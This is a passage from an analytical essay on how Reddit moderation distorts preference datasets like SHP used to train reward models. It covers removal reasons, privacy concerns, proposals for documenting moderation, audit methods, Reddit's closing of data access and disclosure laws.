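| Mistake by a moderator or bot | To score an acceptable answer low |

More data won't solve some of these problems. A reward model's input is a prompt and one response, which doesn't show whether moderators removed the response because another user had already posted the same answer. Training will still link the removal to features of the text, and those features may have had nothing to do with it.

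Replies to removed comments made up 23% of the removals that Chandrasekharan and Gilbert started with, which is too many to ignore. Moderators removed comments for or against Donald Trump depending on the subreddit, so some other labels would contradict each other.

A dataset builder could try to recover the reason for each removal. Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-4o each removed comment and the subreddit's rules, and had it name the rule that the comment broke. They report 87% accuracy for the resulting categories. But GPT-4o is given only the text and its context, so if a bot removed a good answer because the author's account was new, GPT-4o may name a rule that had nothing to do with the removal. Moderators' messages explaining removals are better evidence, where they exist.

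Even a correct reason for removal can produce a misleading preference label. Suppose a dataset contains 900 pairs of brief and long answers from a cooking forum, where voters prefer the brief answer 60% of the time. Moderators of a history forum remove brief answers because their rules require depth. A dataset builder recovers 300 of the removed answers and pairs each with a long answer that survived, labeling the long one as preferred.

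A simple reward model with a single weight for brevity learns a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or +0.41, from the cooking pairs alone. After the builder adds the history pairs, brief answers win 540 of 1,200 comparisons, or 45%, and the weight becomes −0.20. The model now scores long answers to cooking questions higher, although the cooking forum's readers preferred brief ones. Even 180 removal pairs would have canceled the readers' preference, because voters were divided while every removal label favors the long answer.

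If the builder had discarded the removed answers, the weight would have stayed at +0.41. Discarding answers leaves less evidence about them, but labeling them as rejected treats one forum's rule as a preference. A more capable model could learn to apply the rule only to history questions. Even then, the rule would be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot, since someone who asks when a war ended may be happy with one sentence.

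Removals for breaking a forum's house rules are useful to developers building a model for that forum or a tool for its moderators. For a general reward model, the safest removals to use are those with a recorded reason of abuse or spam, preferably as a separate label that developers can weigh against helpfulness. Existing harmlessness datasets already cover much of the same material, which limits what these removals would add.

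### Reusing text that moderators took down

In *Hybrid Approaches*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert acknowledge that using comments removed by moderators is controversial. After discussing it with their ethics board and colleagues, they decided that the insight into how communities govern themselves outweighed the risks, provided they reduced those risks. They collected only public data through Reddit's official interface and left out comments that users had deleted themselves, which "felt qualitatively different" to everyone they consulted. They also say they did not link removed comments to their authors or subreddits, who might not want a research paper to preserve their violations.

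The protection for subreddits has not lasted. *Decoding the Rule Book* uses the collection to train a classifier for each subreddit, and the dataset that Goyal and colleagues built from it lists each comment's subreddit and the comment it replied to. Withholding commenters' names helps, but someone with an archive that copied a comment before it was removed could search for its exact words and find who wrote it.

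Their reply is also weaker for preference data than for research on moderation. They expected their work to help communities by explaining moderation and improving its tools. A company that trains a commercial chatbot on the same comments can't use that benefit to justify doing so, and the commenters have even less reason to expect this use. A reward model outputs only scores, so it won't repeat the comments to its users, but publishing the dataset would make them public again. This could harm people if moderators had removed comments for exposing their private information. A builder who doesn't know why moderators removed each comment can't reliably leave those out.

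## Recording and auditing moderation in dataset documentation

Developers who use forum data need to know what moderators removed and why, but the usual standards for documenting datasets barely cover this. The best-known standard is the questionnaire in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. Some of its questions are related to moderation, such as whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set, whether that sample is representative, when the builders collected it and how they cleaned it. Builders could answer all of these by describing only their own choices, because no question directly addresses what other people removed before collection.

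Li and colleagues cite this standard and conclude from their study of moderation logs that dataset documentation should account for moderation too, though they don't propose a format. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, points out that datasheets summarize a dataset as a whole but don't link one person's contribution to the changes that followed from it. Mushkani proposes a ledger that gives every contribution a permanent identifier and records those links. For a forum, this would mean linking each missing comment to the decision that removed it. Dataset builders couldn't do this alone because moderation logs are private, so removal totals for each subreddit are a more realistic goal.

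For every pair in SHP, Stanford publishes the Reddit identifiers of the post and both comments, along with the comments' posting times, so anyone with access can check the pair against the original thread. It comments only briefly on moderation, saying that the subreddits were well moderated and had policies against harassment and bigotry, and that r/AskHistorians is heavily moderated and expects answers to cite sources. It does not give removal rates, the full rules of any subreddit or scraping dates.

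Researchers sometimes disclose moderation explicitly but very briefly. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents write and vote. Their limitations section notes that "deleted, private, or heavily moderated content is absent" and that this biases the data toward whatever survived the site's filtering. They don't say how much content is missing or what kinds of comments it included. They document their own removals much more precisely. They replaced each removed text with a placeholder giving the reason (spam, a blocklisted phrase or excessive length), and they report that these removals affected fewer than 0.01% of text fields.

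### What a record of moderation should contain

A record for forum data should start with the forum's rules and the dates when they applied. The rules suggest which kinds of answer will be scarce, such as personal anecdotes. They also change, so the current version can mislead someone studying a thread from 2016. Dataset builders should save the rules when they collect the data, look for earlier versions, and ask moderators about account age and karma requirements, which subreddits often keep private.

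The record should also give the removal rate for each community and period, because a pooled rate can hide a heavily filtered forum. If moderators remove 400 of 1,000 comments in one forum and 180 of 9,000 in another, the pooled rate is 5.8%, although the first forum has lost 40% of its comments and the second 2%. For a dataset like SHP, the rate should cover only direct replies to posts, since no other comments can enter a pair. It should count only comments that stayed down, because moderators restore some of what bots remove. Separating removals for abuse, spam, account rules and local rules would also help, because they have very different effects on a reward model.

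Builders should separately report the share of removals made by bots. Archives rarely contain the text that bots removed, so an auditor can use this share to estimate roughly how much text will be hard to recover.

The delay between posting and collection determines whether a dataset includes comments that moderators later removed. Ideally, dataset builders would record when they fetched each comment, as Pushshift did. Otherwise they could publish the median delay and the share of comments they fetched within a day and within a week of posting.

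Dataset documentation should list removed and deleted comments separately, because "we excluded deleted comments" may or may not cover removed ones. Builders should name the data field they checked and report how many comments they dropped for each reason.

Finally, the record should list the builders' own filters in order, with the number of comments lost at each step. Without these numbers, readers cannot compare the builders' influence with the moderators'. SHP's minimum score of 2, for example, may have excluded more comments than moderators removed.

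*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) provides a precedent for recording what is missing from preference data. In the system it describes, a language model describes each prompt and response, for instance by noting whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions. Written rules use these descriptions to decide which of two responses is better. The system stores the steps behind every label and also keeps records of pairs that received no label. In a test on 200 prompts, the language model failed to produce a usable description for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Without a record of where the failures occurred, the 4% failure rate would look minor.

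Lyu and Rahmani also point out that their records prove only that a label follows from the descriptions and rules, not that the descriptions are correct. Similarly, a moderation record can show that a moderator cited a rule against low-effort answers, but not that the answer was poor.

### The record for SHP

Mushkani grades documentation as "reported" if it has enough detail to copy into a record, "partial" if it mentions a subject without that detail, and "not specified" otherwise. Applied to SHP, the grades are:

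| Entry | Stanford's documentation | What outsiders could still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and their dates | Partial: mentions policies against harassment and bigotry, and that r/AskHistorians expects citations | Old public rules, if a web archive has them; past AutoModerator settings only from moderators |
| Removal rate by subreddit and period | Not specified | An estimate from placeholders in the same threads |
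| Share removed by bots | Not specified | Nothing reliable without moderation logs |
| Delay before collection | Partial: gives posting times but no scraping dates | A maximum for each comment |
| Removed and deleted comments | Partial: excludes deleted users, doesn't mention removed text | Whether any placeholders remain in the published text |
| Builders' own filters | Partial: lists the conditions but not the losses at each step | A rough recount from the original threads |

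SHP's documentation was last updated on March 1, 2023. If Stanford collected nothing after that, a comment from June 1, 2021 was at most 638 days old when Stanford scraped it. Stanford started from each subreddit's top-scoring posts of all time, many of which were probably years old by then. Since most removals happen within days, SHP probably contains few comments that moderators removed later.

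No audit can recover the votes that removed comments would have received, or the answers that discouraged users never wrote.

### Querying the stored comments again

An auditor can use SHP's identifiers to request every stored comment from Reddit's data interface and record whether its text is unchanged, edited, or replaced by "[removed]" or "[deleted]". According to *Reddit*, an assessment by the Brazilian research lab NetLab UFRJ of how open the platform's data is, free users can make 100 requests a minute, or 144,000 a day. SHP's pairs contain at most 771,126 different comments, so the audit would take less than six days even with one request per comment.

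This shows only what happened after Stanford collected the comments. The dataset has no identifiers for comments that moderators removed earlier, but the auditor can find traces of them by requesting whole threads with the post identifiers and counting the placeholders. SHP draws on at most 135,000 posts, so requesting every thread would take about a day, or longer if long threads need several requests each.

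Combining the two checks gives an estimate of the removal rate at the time of the scrape. Suppose one subreddit's SHP threads contain 10,000 direct replies that nobody deleted, 900 of which now show "[removed]", and that moderators have removed 1% of the comments stored in SHP since Stanford collected them. If they removed other replies at the same rate, the 9,100 replies still up are 99% of the roughly 9,192 that were up at the time of the scrape. Moderators had therefore already removed about 808, or 8.1%. Comments in SHP had to meet conditions such as a minimum score, so moderators may have been less likely to remove them than other replies. The true rate would then be lower than 8.1%.

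The placeholders don't show what a comment contained, why it disappeared, or whether a bot or a person removed it.

### Copying comments before moderators remove them

An auditor can read removed comments by copying them while they are still up. A program follows the stream of new comments in the chosen subreddits and saves each one's text, identifier and posting time. It requests each comment again after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and records when a placeholder has replaced the text. The auditor then discards any text that users deleted themselves. The 2016–2017 collection of removed comments relied on a single check after one day. Repeated checks would let the auditor measure how removals build up over time and estimate how much removed text to expect in a copy of any age.

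The stream only captures items from after collection starts. In a two-hour test, NetLab UFRJ collected more than 10,000 items, none from before the test began. An auditor can therefore use the stream to study current moderation in SHP's subreddits, but not the past moderation of the threads in the dataset. The stream also misses most of what bots remove immediately.

Reddit's search is an unreliable way to collect posts. NetLab UFRJ searched twice for posts containing "brexit", changing only the order of the results, and the two searches returned different numbers of posts with little overlap. SHP's builders found many of their posts through Reddit's search, so they relied on a filter that no one outside Reddit could fully describe.

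### Asking moderators for their logs

Moderation logs distinguish bots from people and show which comments moderators restored. Li and colleagues obtained logs by contacting moderators through Reddit's moderator mail and agreeing with the willing teams on what to omit or anonymize. When they published, they replaced subreddit names with codes. The same method could work for preference data. An auditor would write to the moderators of the subreddits in the dataset, match the log entries to its threads, and count the comments that stayed removed, separating removals by bots from removals by people.

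Only about one in ten of the moderation teams contacted for the study shared their logs. At that rate, about two of SHP's 18 subreddits would share theirs, and they might be the ones most confident in their moderation. The logs may also be too recent to cover SHP's posts, which all date from before 2023. Those in the study covered a median of 167 days and at most 624. Even complete logs omit moderators' discussions with each other and their messages to users, which may contain the real reason for a removal.

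### Asking people to judge the missing text

Counts don't show whether the missing text was worth keeping, so someone has to read it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* for the automated filters that developers use to clean web text before pretraining. They ran four such filters on sentences from a public web crawl, along with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to discard each one. They could also describe the harm that keeping or losing it might cause.

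The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One filter flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, and a student objected that people with the condition would lose health information.

The researchers deliberately included more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the sample isn't typical of flagged text, and these percentages don't mean that about nine in ten of the filters' decisions are wrong. The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also interns on the research team, not representatives of the groups that the filters affected.

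Stranisci and colleagues could also test which groups lost the most text, because the web crawl keeps sentences that a filter later discards. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The researchers recommend publishing such rates with a filter's word list. Forum moderation is harder to test this way because the public thread no longer contains the removed text.

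For a forum dataset, an auditor could show members of the subreddit a mixture of removed and surviving comments without saying which were removed. The members would judge separately whether each comment breaks the rules and whether it would have helped the person who asked, since a good answer can break a rule. The view of moderation as quality control would gain support if they found most removed comments unhelpful. If they found many helpful, the dataset has probably lost useful answers. But the auditor would first have to get the text of the removed comments from a stream or from moderators, and people who have stayed in a subreddit may agree with its moderators more than those who left.

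### Audits that look only inside the dataset

Many audits of preference data look for bad labels rather than missing responses. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for contradictions in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, which doesn't come from a forum. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They measured how much showing a language model one of these neighbors as an example changed its estimate of how likely people were to make the recorded choice. They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual average changes and had a second language model compare each one with the neighbor that contradicted it most.

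The second model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons. Flipping or dropping the faulty labels raised the accuracy of a retrained model by about half a percentage point. The method therefore helps clean labels, but it can't detect the effects of moderation because it only compares pairs within the same dataset. If moderators had removed every personal anecdote from a forum, the remaining labels could still agree perfectly with one another.

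This kind of cleaning might even widen such a gap. Suppose a few anecdotes survived moderation and voters preferred them, while most pairs for similar questions favor another style. The pairs with anecdotes could then look like labeling errors. Song and colleagues protect rare records from being dropped, but they measure only the rarity of the prompt, so their method doesn't protect an unusual answer to a common question.

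### Who can get the data in late 2026

Audits that depend on Reddit's public data interface will soon be impossible for most outsiders. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit stopped accepting new requests for access on October 31, 2026. On January 12, 2027, it will start cutting off apps and users that haven't registered or responded to the company, and in March it will end public access, except for partners with written agreements. In August 2026, Reddit was still promising to support limited public access. Someone who already has access therefore has about three months left to query SHP's comments again.

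Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) reports that people who read Reddit without an account will also soon lose access to its communities. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, cites an interview in which Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the change was meant to improve the user experience, strengthen the advertising business and stop bots from scraping the site's data.

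Reddit restricted access to its API in April 2023 and soon afterwards cut off the open archive Pushshift, which later reopened only for moderators. Researchers still hold copies of Pushshift's older files. For threads from the period SHP covers, these files may now be the best source outside Reddit of comments that moderators later removed, although they lack most of the comments that bots removed.

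Developers with a license will be able to keep using Reddit's data after the public interface closes, while independent auditors will lose access to it. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that existing agreements will continue. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* quotes Reddit as requiring a contract for any commercial use, including AI training. Techdirt's *Reddit stories* describes a data agreement with Google and a lawsuit against companies, including Perplexity, that obtained Reddit content through Google's search results. It is unclear whether licensees also receive information about removals. If they do, they could complete most of the record proposed here.

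Reddit has a separate program for academics, but accounts of it differ. OpenMined, which is helping Reddit build the program, reports "dozens of researchers" in the trial in *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* Snurb (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, summarizes an October 2025 talk in which researcher Ari Stillman said the program had failed to materialize. There may be a small trial that most people who want to use it cannot access.

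The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to platform data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU, and only from services the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Lofgren (2024), a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Reddit that it did not have this status. Unless the Commission has designated it since, researchers can't use this route to demand Reddit's moderation records. NetLab UFRJ found no difference between the access Reddit offered in the EU and in Brazil or the UK.

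### What disclosure laws require

Two recent laws require developers to describe their training data, but neither requires them to report how moderators had already filtered the sources. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. In it, they name their main sources, including large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most, and describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and kept illegal content out of the training data.

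California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets. The summary must state when the data was collected, whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and why. These details partly cover two entries in the proposed record, the delay before collection and the builders' own filters. A developer could probably comply with both laws by naming Reddit as a source, without mentioning that anyone had removed comments there.

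### Objections to disclosure

Li and colleagues want better documentation of moderation but "strongly caution" against making all of it visible to the public, because moderators could face harassment. Publishing totals without names removes most of this risk, but in the news subreddit where one person did 72% of the moderation work, a count of human removals would largely describe that person's work. Li and colleagues could replace subreddit names with codes, but a dataset's users need to know which forum each figure describes. For forums with few active moderators, dataset builders could publish a range or combine counts from several months.

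Privacy is a harder problem, because the identifiers that let an auditor check SHP can also be used to find a comment's author. If commenters delete their comments on Reddit, the text stays in every copy of the dataset. Brach and colleagues masked personal details and passwords in the Moltbook data but kept account names so that others could follow the conversations. They warn that the result isn't guaranteed to be anonymous, and they promise to act on takedown requests within 30 days. Builders of a forum dataset could publish only totals and share identifiers and removed text only with auditors who agree to protect them. This would protect commenters better, but the builders would decide who may check their work.

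Publishing detailed rules could also help spammers. If a record shows that a subreddit holds comments from accounts less than ten days old, a spammer can learn how long to wait. Recording only that there is an age requirement would help spammers much less, and developers could still see that newcomers' answers may be missing. Publishing the exact threshold is less risky for a dataset of old comments, since moderators may have changed it by the time the record appears.

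Another objection is that volunteers would have to do extra work for companies that profit from their forums. Dataset builders should therefore compile the record themselves and pay moderators for any help. Moderators might also benefit from the figures. Li and colleagues argue that moderators have little bargaining power with platforms partly because nobody can measure how much they contribute.

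Opponents of moderation could quote a high removal rate as proof of censorship, even if most of the removed comments were spam. Stranisci and colleagues similarly worry that people might use their findings to argue against measures to combat hate speech. The best protection is to publish the reasons for removal along with the rate. Those figures would be harder to misuse than the site-wide totals Reddit already releases twice a year.
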